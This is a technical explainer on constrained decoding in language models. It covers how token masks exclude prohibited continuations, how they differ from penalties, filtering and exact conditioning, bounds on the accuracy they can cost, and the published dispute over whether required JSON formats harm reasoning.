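# Excluding prohibited continuations during language model decoding, and what it costs in capability

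## How a model's next word is restricted before it is chosen

Constrained decoding controls what a large language model writes. The model produces text one small piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. Software called a decoder then picks one. In constrained decoding, the decoder first removes every piece that would break a rule, so the forbidden text never appears. Engineers mostly use this to get output that other software can read, such as a form with every field filled in. It can also keep out an unsafe instruction, a copied passage or an unwanted line of reasoning. Whether a prohibition makes the model worse at legitimate tasks depends a good deal on what the rule removes.

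### From a prefix to a token

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English per token, and splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can write.

At each step, the model reads the whole text so far, called the prefix, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so the softmax formula turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the prefix "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for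 "that", and softmax turns them into 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The decoder then chooses a token, either greedily or by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "all", so the same prompt always gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "that" comes up about 8 times in 100. Most deployed systems sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. They usually also set a temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Researchers who compare decoding methods still often use greedy decoding, because it removes chance from the comparison. The decoder adds the chosen token to the prefix, and the process repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

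### The mask

A mask excludes prohibited tokens after the model computes the logits and before the decoder chooses the next token. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) describe the usual loop in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*. The decoder passes the prefix and the vocabulary to a checking program. The checker appends each token to the prefix and returns 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The decoder then sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero and picks from the rest.

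In practice, the decoder excludes prohibited tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity before softmax, which gives them a probability of exactly zero and rescales the probabilities of the others. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains that top-k filtering, a common setting, does the same to all but the k highest-scoring tokens, and that greedy decoding is the case where k is 1. A constraint differs from top-k filtering only in selecting tokens by a rule instead of by rank.

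The checker nearly always runs on unfinished text, so "acceptable" has to mean that some continuation could still satisfy the rule. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a sum of odd integers whose total is even. If the model has written "1+2", adding "+" would fix 2 as one of the numbers, and because 2 is even, no continuation could then satisfy the request. Adding "2" is acceptable, because "1+22" can still become "1+221".

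Here is that step with five tokens and invented logits:

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Can the sum still be valid? | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 2.08 | 0.40 | no | 0 |
| end of text | 1.79 | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.15 | yes (1+221) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.10 | yes (1+21) | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.05 | yes (1+25) | 0.17 |

The three surviving tokens held 0.30 of the probability between them, so the decoder divides each of their probabilities by 0.30. Their odds against one another stay the same: "2" was three times as likely as "5" before the mask and still is. Greedy decoding would have written "+" and now writes "2". Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rule as

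$$P_C(s \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{P(s \mid \text{prefix})}{Z} \quad \text{if } s \text{ is allowed, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, 0.30 in the example. If Z is 1, the mask has changed nothing. A Z close to 0 means that the decoder is forcing the model onto text to which it gave very little probability. Z must never be exactly 0, or there would be nothing left to choose.

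The example also shows a weakness of masking. The "2" in "1+2" was legal when the decoder picked it, since "1+21" was still possible, but it ruled out the obvious answer, "1+3". The mask keeps the output legal but doesn't account for how awkward the legal continuations are. Masking therefore differs from exact conditioning, which samples whole outputs from the model's own distribution restricted to the permitted ones.

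Checkers can also be wrong. Deciding whether unfinished code can still become a valid program is impossible in general, as Nagy and colleagues note, so practical checkers for such rules use approximations. A checker that rejects prefixes with valid endings prevents the model from producing some legitimate outputs. If it accepts prefixes that have no valid ending, the decoder reaches dead ends and has to backtrack or stop.

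### Other ways to keep text out

A mask makes an unwanted token impossible to choose, whereas prompting, training and reweighting only change its probability. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, describe this in terms of the support, the set of tokens that the decoder can still emit. They had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, write code in a specialised language for graphics processors. At one position, an ordinary grammar mask accepted any well-formed name, which left 32,451 tokens open, and the model wrote the name of a variable that did not exist. A mask that allowed only the variables already declared in the program made this error impossible. A mask therefore always blocks the tokens its rule excludes, but the model can still make errors that the rule permits.

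Zhang and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers, whether the output ever ends, or whether the program does what the user wanted. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, in remarks that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog in 2024, said failures under constraints are rarer but more catastrophic, because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

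**Prompting** acts before generation starts. An instruction such as "answer in JSON" (a text format for data with named fields) changes the model's context, and so the next-word probabilities, but not its weights (the numbers set by training). The instruction does not guarantee the format, and according to the documentation for Anthropic's *Structured outputs* feature, which uses constrained decoding, malformed output can occur even with careful prompting. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to take the last letters of eight names and return them as JSON. Qwen3.5-27B produced JSON that their software could parse in 82.4% of cases with the prompt alone and 93.8% with a mask. Gemma2-9B went from 0% to 100%. The researchers rejected correct JSON if the model had wrapped it in the code-block markers common in chat, so the 0% overstates how badly Gemma2-9B follows instructions. Qwen3.5-27B's remaining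 failures with the mask were probably outputs that hit the length limit before they were complete, though Nguyen and colleagues do not break them down.

Training changes the model's weights, and therefore its logits for every prompt. Developers can train a model to prefer acceptable continuations, which may make unacceptable ones very rare but still leaves them possible. Training can also change behaviour on prompts unrelated to the prohibition, whereas switching off a mask restores the model's original behaviour exactly.

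**Soft penalties** are applied to the same logits as a mask, at the same point, but subtract a finite amount. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "+" in the table would reduce its probability from 0.40 to about 0.08. OpenAI's guide describes two such penalties that discourage repetition. One grows with the number of times a token has already appeared, and the other is a flat deduction for any token that has appeared. According to the guide, values up to 2 strongly suppress repetition but can noticeably degrade the text.

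A large enough penalty on a token works almost like a mask. OpenAI lets developers add a bias between −100 and 100 to any token's logit, and its help page describes −100 as blocking the token "in most cases". In the page's example, removing the word "time" from continuations of "Once upon a" takes two bans, because "time" with a space in front of it is a different token from "time" without one. With both tokens banned, the model continued fluently with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from the opening of a famous poem. Banning tokens does not reliably exclude a word, however, because a model whose vocabulary can spell any string can usually still spell the word with smaller tokens. A checker that reads the text itself can detect the word regardless of which tokens spell it.

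**Output filtering** uses a separate check to accept or reject the model's output after it is complete. After a rejection, the system can refuse, substitute something else or try again. The filter doesn't change the model's probabilities, and if its check is sound, nothing forbidden reaches the user. When the rule is hard to satisfy, retrying can take many attempts, with an average of twenty if one output in twenty passes. Filtering also affects reasoning differently from masking, because the model writes the rest of its output with the forbidden passage in context, whereas a mask stops it from writing that passage at all.

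### What a mask does to reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Here, a reasoning path means only that sequence of written tokens. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), separates three ways to control a model without retraining it: prompting it, altering the activations inside the network, and decoding, which modifies only the logits or the probabilities. Masking is a decoding method. A mask acts after the network has finished its computation for that step, including whatever led it to give "+" a probability of 0.40.

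The mask affects later computation only through the text, because the model reads a different prefix at the next step. If a rule bans writing a certain conclusion, the network may well still compute it and express it in other words or act on it in the final answer. But a model that multiplies two long numbers by writing down the partial products uses the text as its working memory. If the rule forbids those lines, the model may have nowhere else to keep the results. A loss of capability is easiest to explain in cases like this.

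### Three kinds of constraint

Nguyen and colleagues sort constraints by what they remove. A *format constraint* fixes the shape of the output but not its content. For example, they require a JSON object with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, and either field may hold any text. A *validity constraint* rules out answers that cannot be correct. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is an integer from 0 to 999, so the mask permits only those. A *reasoning constraint* limits the steps or wording the model may use to reach its answer. Nguyen and colleagues made models open with "Let's think step by step" by barring every other opening.

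Sorting masks this way is useful because each kind requires different knowledge. A format constraint can be written without knowing anything about the question. A validity constraint requires a fact about the possible answers, such as that AIME answers run from 0 to 999, and facts like this are easy to find and certain. A reasoning constraint requires someone to judge which paths are good, usually without knowing the solution. Nguyen and colleagues treat the filtering of prohibited content as a natural extension of validity constraints, and the mechanism is the same. But the AIME range excludes only wrong answers, while a safety rule may exclude a passage that correctly answers the user's question.

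### Measuring the capability tax

The capability tax is the performance that a model loses on legitimate tasks because a constraint is in force:

$$\text{tax} = \text{score without the constraint} - \text{score with the constraint}$$

A negative tax means that the constraint helped. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) uses this kind of subtraction for required formats and shows how easily it can mislead. A model that must answer in JSON usually gets a prompt that asks for JSON, so comparing it with ordinary free text changes both the prompt and the mask. The paper separated the two effects on six open-weight models and found that the request in the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average and the mask lowered them by a further 1.6. These results bear directly on the long dispute over whether JSON harms reasoning.

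A fair test therefore keeps the model, prompt and scoring the same and only switches the mask on or off, but the mask itself can change more than one thing. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) tested small models that had to name one of ten software tools, or answer "None" if no tool fitted. A grammar that permits only those eleven answers also determines where the model stops writing. To separate the two effects, Lee sent byte-identical prompts under three conditions: free text with room for 256 tokens, free text cut off at the end of the first line, and one line with the mask. For the smallest model, working in Korean, the cut-off alone lowered accuracy on the "None" questions by 20.0 points, and adding the mask then raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the first and third conditions would have shown a difference of half a point and hidden both effects.

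Scoring can also mislead. In the same experiments, the mask turned 698 wrong answers on "None" questions into right ones, but in 545 of those cases the unmasked output had contained no readable answer. Making the output readable is useful, but it isn't evidence of better judgment. Nguyen and colleagues saw a milder version of this on school mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from the mask making models write 28 instead of 28.00, which their exact-match scoring had counted as an error, so a more lenient scorer would have measured a smaller gain.

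Checking the vocabulary at every step slows generation. The system that Zhang and colleagues built generated text about 17% more slowly on average than unconstrained decoding. The first request with a new format can also be slow, Sanders explained, because OpenAI has to convert the format into a grammar. Constraints can raise or lower the number of tokens a model produces. Letting the model reason freely and masking only its final answer added fewer than 15 tokens in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, while a mask on the whole JSON output cut Qwen3-1.7B's average on the school problems from 221 tokens to 129. These changes in speed and length don't in themselves make an answer worse, unless the test also limits length. Nguyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 600 tokens in most of their experiments, and under a cap like that, a constraint that makes a model wordier can keep it from reaching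 the answer.

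## What the mathematics of masking implies for capability

Part of the capability loss from masking follows from the definition of a mask. If a model samples its output and the prompt stays the same, masking cannot make any permitted output less likely. The model can therefore lose accuracy only by losing correct outputs that the rule forbids. That loss can still be large, because some rules forbid almost every text in which the model would have worked out the right answer.

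### The probability of an allowed output

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For a prompt x and an output y of T tokens, the last of which marks the end,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where the subscript <t stands for all the tokens before step t. At each step, the decoder divides the probability of every surviving token by Z, the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows there. An output that obeys the rule survives every step, so its probability goes through one division per token:

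$$P_C(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \cdots \times Z_T}$$

An output that breaks the rule has probability 0. Nguyen and colleagues derive this formula, as do Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. Every Z is a probability, so the product in the denominator is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot make an allowed output less likely.

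*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates the formula with a small example. A model writes three binary digits, and each of the eight possible strings has a probability of 1/8. Exactly one digit must be 1, which leaves 001, 010 and 100. For 100, the mask removes nothing at the first digit. After the 1, only 0 is legal, so Z is 1/2 at both the second and third digits. The product is 1/4, and dividing 1/8 by 1/4 raises the string's probability to 1/2. For 001 and 010, the mask forces only the last digit, so the product is 1/2 and each string's probability rises only to 1/4.

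The same conclusion follows if the decoder samples from the original probabilities and draws again whenever the token is illegal, which is equivalent to sampling from the rescaled ones. A masked run and an unmasked run are then identical until the first illegal draw, so if the unmasked run never makes one, the two outputs match word for word.

### A limit on the loss

A model's accuracy without a mask has two parts: the probability of outputs that are correct and allowed, and the probability of outputs that are correct and prohibited. The mask reduces the second part to zero and cannot reduce the first. Therefore

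$$\text{accuracy with the mask} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy without it} - P(\text{correct and prohibited}).$$

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and 3% of all its outputs are correct but contain a forbidden phrase. With the mask, its accuracy is at least 77%. It would fall that far only if every run the mask diverted ended in a wrong answer, including those that would have been wrong without the mask.

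By the same arithmetic, masking can raise accuracy by at most the probability that the unmasked model's output is both wrong and prohibited. If the unmasked model breaks a rule in 2% of its outputs, enforcing that rule with a mask therefore cannot change accuracy by more than 2 percentage points in either direction. These limits hold for each question, so they also hold for the average over a test. A developer can estimate both limits without building the mask, by running the unmasked model and counting the right and wrong answers that break the rule.

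The proof requires both conditions to use the same model, prompt and scoring method, with one sampled output per question. Any temperature works if it stays fixed. "Prohibited" here means blocked by the checker, so outputs that a faulty checker blocks count as prohibited even if the written rule allows them.

Settings that discard unlikely tokens can break the guarantee. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Suppose two allowed tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, three prohibited ones have 0.1 each, and the chosen total is 0.6. Without a mask, top-p keeps both allowed tokens. If the mask is applied before the cut-off, the more likely token's probability rises to 0.71, which is enough to reach the total by itself, so the other allowed token is discarded. Applying the cut-off first avoids this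 but may leave no allowed tokens.

The limit does not cover greedy decoding. For example, a model might open its answer to a question with a prohibited word 40% of the time and then answer correctly. It uses one of two allowed openings the rest of the time, one that leads to a wrong answer (35%) and one that leads to the right answer (25%). Under sampling, the mask lowers accuracy from 65% to 42%, which is within the limit of a 40-point loss. Greedy decoding picks the most likely opening, so the mask switches it from the prohibited opening to the one that leads to a wrong answer, and accuracy on this question falls from 100% to zero.

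*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that under greedy decoding, masking does not change an output that already satisfies the constraint. Over a whole test, masking can therefore lose only the questions on which the unmasked greedy output was correct but prohibited. The sampling probabilities do not determine how many such questions there are, so the greedy outputs must be counted.

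The limit also does not cover changes to the prompt, which alter the model's probabilities before masking. Lee and colleagues found that the larger part of the loss from required formats came from the request in the prompt, so the inequality does not apply to that part.

Even where the conditions hold, the limit is useless if the rule excludes nearly everything the model would have written. In Le (2026), *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, for example, models had to fill in a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field, and the mask forced them to write the field names exactly. In one comparison, Le kept the prompt the same and changed only the enforced name of the reasoning field, from "steps" to a full instruction to solve the problem step by step. At a temperature of 0.8, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on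 school mathematics problems by 7.9 points and lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B by 13.6. Hardly any model would choose a whole sentence as a field name, so the mask excludes nearly all the correct outputs a model would have written, and the inequality permits almost any loss. Le did not test the models without a mask, so these figures compare two masks and do not measure a capability tax.

### When the rule always allows the correct answer

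Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower accuracy in a special case where the masked and unmasked models share the same reasoning trace and the mask applies only to the final answer. They also assume that the correct answer satisfies the constraint, so the mask removes only wrong answers.

The correct answer becomes strictly more likely if, at some step on the path to it, the mask removes a token to which the model gave some probability, because one of the Z values is then below 1. Suppose the answer is 28. The model writes "28" with a probability of 0.9, then stops with a probability of 0.6 or adds a decimal point with a probability of 0.4, so it gives the exact answer 54% of the time. If the mask requires an integer and doesn't change the first step, it removes the decimal point and the figure rises to 90%. The more closely the rule describes the correct answer, the more wrong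 tokens it removes along the way and the larger the gain.

The proof depends on defining a correct answer as one that is right and also has a form the constraint accepts. JSON inside code-block markers therefore counts as wrong even without the mask. If a more lenient scorer accepted it, the mask would be excluding correct outputs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails in that case, and they advise developers to write constraints that admit every format they would accept.

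It also matters that the trace is fixed, which is the case if the model reasons without a mask and masking begins with the answer. If the mask also covers the reasoning, as it does when the reasoning and answer go into one JSON object, it may change the reasoning, and only the general inequality applies.

The theorem concerns sampling, but Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding (temperature 0, no sampling) in their standard experiments. Only their runs on the AIME competition problems used the models' default sampling settings. The half of the theorem that rules out a loss still holds under greedy decoding, because an answer that is already correct and allowed stays the same. The guarantee of a gain does not hold, since greedy decoding may replace one wrong answer with another. The accuracy gains they report are therefore experimental findings that do not follow from the proof alone.

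For constraints on the reasoning itself, Nguyen and colleagues treat each reasoning trace and its answer as a pair and distinguish three cases:

- **The constraint excludes every good pair.** The model can no longer produce a correct answer by a permitted route, and accuracy falls to zero.
- **The constraint keeps only good pairs.** Accuracy is 100%, but writing such a rule would require knowing the solution in advance.
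- **The constraint keeps some good pairs and excludes others, while some bad pairs remain.** Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect is indeterminate in general.

Almost every practical rule belongs to the last case, where the effect on accuracy is indeterminate but the inequality still bounds it. Suppose a model solves 70% of its problems, and a banned phrase appears in 10% of all its outputs alongside a correct answer and in another 15% alongside a wrong one. With the ban, accuracy must lie between 60% and 85%. Where it falls in that range depends on what the model writes instead of the phrase, which can't be predicted from the formula. The model loses nothing if it makes the same step in other words, but it may lose the whole 10 points if it skips the step.

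### Masking and exact conditioning

Much of the criticism of masking in research papers concerns a different comparison. The critics compare masking with exact conditioning. If P(allowed) is the total probability of the allowed set, exact conditioning gives each allowed output the probability

$$P(y \mid x, \text{allowed}) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(\text{allowed} \mid x)}.$$

Exact conditioning divides the probability of every allowed output by the same number, which preserves their ranking, as Saibo Geng explains in *Constrained Decoding is Posterior Inference*. Masking can change the ranking because it divides each output's probability by that output's own product of Z values. In the three-digit example, exact conditioning gives each string a probability of 1/3, while masking gives 100 a higher probability than the others.

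The difference can be much larger. Suppose a model can open its output in two ways:

| Opening | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Share under masking | Share under exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90% | 8% |
| B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10% | 92% |

Suppose a model opens with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and its ending is valid 1% of the time after A and always after B. Both openings can lead to a valid ending, so the mask doesn't change the choice between them. The model still opens with A in 90% of runs, and the mask then forces an ending that the model would have chosen only 1% of the time. Exact conditioning instead samples complete valid outputs in proportion to their probability under the model. Valid outputs that open with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that open with B have 0.1, so exact conditioning opens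 with B in 0.1 / 0.109, or about 92%, of runs.

If B is the correct answer, the masked and unmasked models are both right 10% of the time, while exact conditioning would be right about 92% of the time. In this example, masking misses an 82-point improvement but doesn't make the model less accurate. Reports of "distortion" measure the shortfall against a better sampler, not a loss relative to the unmasked model, so they are easy to misread.

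Masking is sometimes more accurate than exact conditioning. If the rare valid ending of A is the only correct output, the unmasked model produces it 0.9% of the time, exact conditioning 8% and masking 90%. Exact conditioning preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to allowed outputs, and those may favor an incorrect output.

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, compare masking with exact conditioning. Each possible next token has a survival probability, the chance that the unmasked model would go on from there to an allowed output. Exact conditioning multiplies each token's probability by its survival probability and rescales. Masking treats every survival probability above zero as if it were 1. Alpay and Senturk prove that the two methods agree at a given step only if all the allowed tokens have the same survival probability. They also use the ratio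 of the highest survival probability to the lowest to derive a limit on how much the two methods' probabilities can differ. This limit drops below 100 percentage points, and so becomes informative, only when the ratio is less than about 7. In the example of A and B, the ratio is 100, so the limit is uninformative.

Computing survival probabilities exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, which is infeasible for a real model, though several algorithms approximate these probabilities. Output filtering with retries samples from the exact distribution without computing survival probabilities. In the example of A and B, it would take about nine attempts on average.

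Bans on common words are especially likely to cause this kind of distortion. Geng considers a ban on the token "the", for which masking may be a very bad approximation of exact conditioning. A masked model can still write "one of", which usually leads to "the", and the ban takes effect only at that point. Exact conditioning would make the model less likely to start the phrase.

An experiment in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) appears at first to be a counterexample to the inequality. The researchers prompted Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, to generate a binary string ending in 1, and it did so about 90% of the time. They then applied a mask based on a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings starting with 1. Only 30% of the masked outputs ended in 1, because any output that started with 0 had to be 00000. Park and colleagues conclude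 that masking had effectively ruined the model's ability to follow the prompt.

The inequality allows a fall of 60 points only if at least 60% of the unmasked outputs were correct strings that the grammar excluded. That is plausible, since the prompt did not ask for five digits and many of the model's strings had other lengths. The model lost a great deal if any string ending in 1 counts as a success, but masking cannot have reduced the number of successes if they must also satisfy the grammar. A better sampler would have helped under either definition, since exact conditioning would favour the eight permitted strings that both start and end with 1, as Park and colleagues show.

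### The information cost of a rule

Some papers measure the effect of a constraint as a quantity of information. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the constrained distribution from the original one. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one, and averages this over the outputs that the constrained model writes. Under exact conditioning the ratio is the same for every allowed output, 1/P(allowed), so the cost is

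$$-\log P(\text{allowed} \mid x).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence of exact conditioning from the original model is measured in bits, and it grows by one bit each time the allowed set's probability halves. No other distribution confined to the allowed set has a smaller divergence. Le derives this result for a single token, where the divergence is minus the logarithm of Z, and the same algebra works for whole outputs. For masking, the divergence is the sum of these single-token divergences, averaged over the outputs that the masked model generates. Reddy and colleagues call this sum the "projection tax". In the example of A and B, the divergence is 3.2 bits for exact conditioning and 6.0 bits for masking.

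This tax depends only on how much probability the rule removes, not on whether the removed outputs were right, so despite its name it doesn't measure lost accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half. Banning either answer incurs a tax of one bit, but banning the wrong one raises accuracy to 100%, while banning the correct one lowers it to zero. The tax can also be large when accuracy doesn't change. If a model opens 99% of its replies with "Sure!" and is equally accurate without it, banning the word incurs a tax of 6.6 bits.

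The divergence between the masked and unmasked models limits how far masking can move accuracy. Le shows that the change, in either direction, is at most the square root of half the divergence, measured with natural logarithms. For a divergence of one bit, this bound allows a change of up to 59 percentage points, although the true maximum is 50. The probability that the unmasked model breaks the rule is also an upper limit on the change, and it is never looser than the divergence bound. It is also easier to measure, since it only requires counting how many ordinary outputs break the rule.

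### Answers too short for the working

Reddy and colleagues argue that a high projection tax leads to wrong answers in practice, because the mask repeatedly pushes the model through text it would not have written. They illustrate this with the question "If 3(2x−1) = 81, what is x?" The mask permitted only a JSON object with a single field for the answer. At the first few tokens, the permitted tokens together had almost no probability, and the model went on to answer 27. It gave the correct answer, 14, when it first wrote an unrestricted draft and then filled in the JSON with the draft in view.

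The number 27 is the value of 2x−1, a result from halfway through the calculation. The mask forced the model through unlikely text and also removed the lines in which the model could have finished the calculation. A draft fixes both problems, so the example cannot show which one caused the error.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the lack of room for working can matter on its own. Their argument uses circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit from the bits they receive. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of operations that have to happen one after another. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow with the input, but only at a moderate (polynomial) rate. Besides the usual AND, OR and NOT, the gates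 can test whether enough of their inputs are 1. TC0 circuits can multiply, divide and sort, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). However, they cannot carry out a sequence of dependent steps that gets longer as the problem grows, unless some shortcut exists.

A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), explains how this makes the network comparable to a circuit of fixed depth. It also reports that transformers become strictly more powerful if they can write intermediate tokens and read them back. Each written token gives the model another pass through its layers, with the earlier results available as input.

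The proof by Banerjee and colleagues concerns a grammar that permits only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". The longest of these outputs sets a maximum number of tokens, which stays the same however long the question is. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce each step of the model. The mask adds only a multiplication by a table of zeros and ones. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth, so everything the masked model can compute is in TC0.

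Reachability, the problem of deciding whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another, is believed to lie outside TC0. It is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a machine allowed to guess can solve with very little memory. If TC0 and NL are different, as most theorists believe, no model confined to "yes" or "no" can solve reachability on maps of every size. Without that constraint, some transformer can, because it can write down each step of an ordinary algorithm as it goes.

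The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, deterministic decoding, and arithmetic precision that grows only logarithmically with input length. The theorem does not depend on distorted probabilities, and Banerjee and colleagues note that it would hold even for an ideal constrained decoder. It is also consistent with the inequality for sampling, because a grammar of short answers prohibits every output that contains working, and those outputs may include all the model's correct ones.

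The theorem also describes only what happens as inputs grow without bound, so it doesn't give a size at which a given model must fail. The transformer that solves the problem by writing out its steps is a mathematical construction, not a trained system. Membership in TC0 also doesn't mean that a trained model can do a task in one pass. For example, long multiplication is in TC0, but a real model may still need to write out the partial products.

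A model can lose capability without a mask, because a prompt that successfully asks for a one-word answer removes the written reasoning just as completely. Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on word problems with symbols in place of numbers. When the models gave only a short answer, masking changed their accuracy by between −1 and +5 points. Accuracy with unmasked written reasoning was up to 8 points higher than with masked short answers, though two models showed no difference. The prompts for the two kinds of answer also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of written reasoning. The short-answer results suggest that the mask itself did little harm.

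The remedy that follows from the proof is to let the model reason before it answers. Banerjee and colleagues show that if the grammar permits this, a suitable transformer can again carry out any step-by-step computation and still give its final answer in the required form. Their CRANE algorithm is a practical version of this idea. Their theorem does not extend to grammars with infinitely many possible outputs, and they leave that case open. Such grammars include one for JSON objects with a free-text reasoning field of unlimited length, and one for ordinary prose with a few words banned, which leaves the model as much room for intermediate steps as it had before.

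## Experiments with required output formats

Most measurements of capability loss come from tests in which a model must answer in a fixed format, usually JSON. Researchers have argued over these tests since 2024. Requiring a format usually also changes the prompt, and often how the answer is read, so a loss blamed on the mask may have another cause.

### The first results and the replies

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024). They tested five models of the time under four arrangements. In the loosest, the model answered in ordinary text. In the second, it did the same and then converted its answer to the required format in a separate step. In the third, the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The strictest used JSON mode, a setting that model providers offer for producing valid JSON. They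 averaged each score over nine wordings of the prompt and used another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the final answers from the text.

Two of the tasks recur throughout the dispute. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems told as short stories, and Last Letter asks for the last letters of four names, joined together. Three of the models scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Task | Ordinary text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode |
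|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning and that stricter ones generally harm it more. But they also found that the order of the fields explained some of the worst results. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response on Last Letter put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model wrote its reasoning too late to use it in the answer. JSON mode left the order of the fields open, but a mask for the full schema (the list of required fields and what each may contain) could have required the reasoning to come first.

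Malformed output accounts for another part of the losses. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K when the prompt specified the JSON fields, and 60% of those outputs failed to parse. When the prompt asked for JSON without naming the fields, the same model scored 87.0%. Llama-3-8B fell from 70.1% to 28.0% on Last Letter with a JSON prompt, but parsing failures explain little of that drop because they affected only 0.15% of its outputs.

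Required formats often improved accuracy on classification tasks. On a test that asks for the right diagnosis out of 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 41.6% in ordinary text to 84.9% in JSON mode, perhaps because the format left fewer ways to give a wrong or unreadable answer. When Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with a mask that enforces a full schema, the differences from ordinary text were much smaller than in the table. The model lost 2.9 points on GSM8K and gained 3.0 on Last Letter.

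Will Kurt went through the raw outputs that Tam and colleagues had published and replied in *Say What You Mean*. Kurt works for .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software and so has a stake in the result. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama-3-8B on Last Letter required the model to use "the tool", but did not describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields the model had to fill in.

Kurt then scored one set of recorded free-text answers from Llama-3-8B in three ways. A strict pattern that accepted only four letters in a row marked 35% of the answers correct. Claude 3 Haiku, the reader that Tam and colleagues had used, marked 57% correct. A few handwritten patterns that also accepted answers such as "e-S-S-E" and "AAA R" marked 61% correct. The choice of scorer alone therefore changed the result by 26 points, more than many of the effects in dispute.

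With the same prompt, adding the mask raised accuracy slightly. Llama-3-8B rose from 66% to 68% on Last Letter with a free-text prompt, and from 73% to 77% with a prompt that described the JSON and gave an example. Last Letter has only 150 questions, so the gains are about three and six questions. The mask also required the answer to have exactly four letters, which restricts the answer itself as well as its format, and Kurt's comparison does not separate the two effects.

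*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) repeated these tests with improved prompts. Llama-3-8B again did about as well with masked JSON as with free text, or slightly better, on all three tasks. GPT-4o-mini also scored nearly the same either way on GSM8K and Last Letter, but it did worse with a schema mask on Shuffled Objects, which asks who ends up with which item after a series of swaps. Its score on that task fell from 95.1% in free text to 89.8% with the mask when the prompt had no worked examples, and from 92.7% to 65.9% when it had three.

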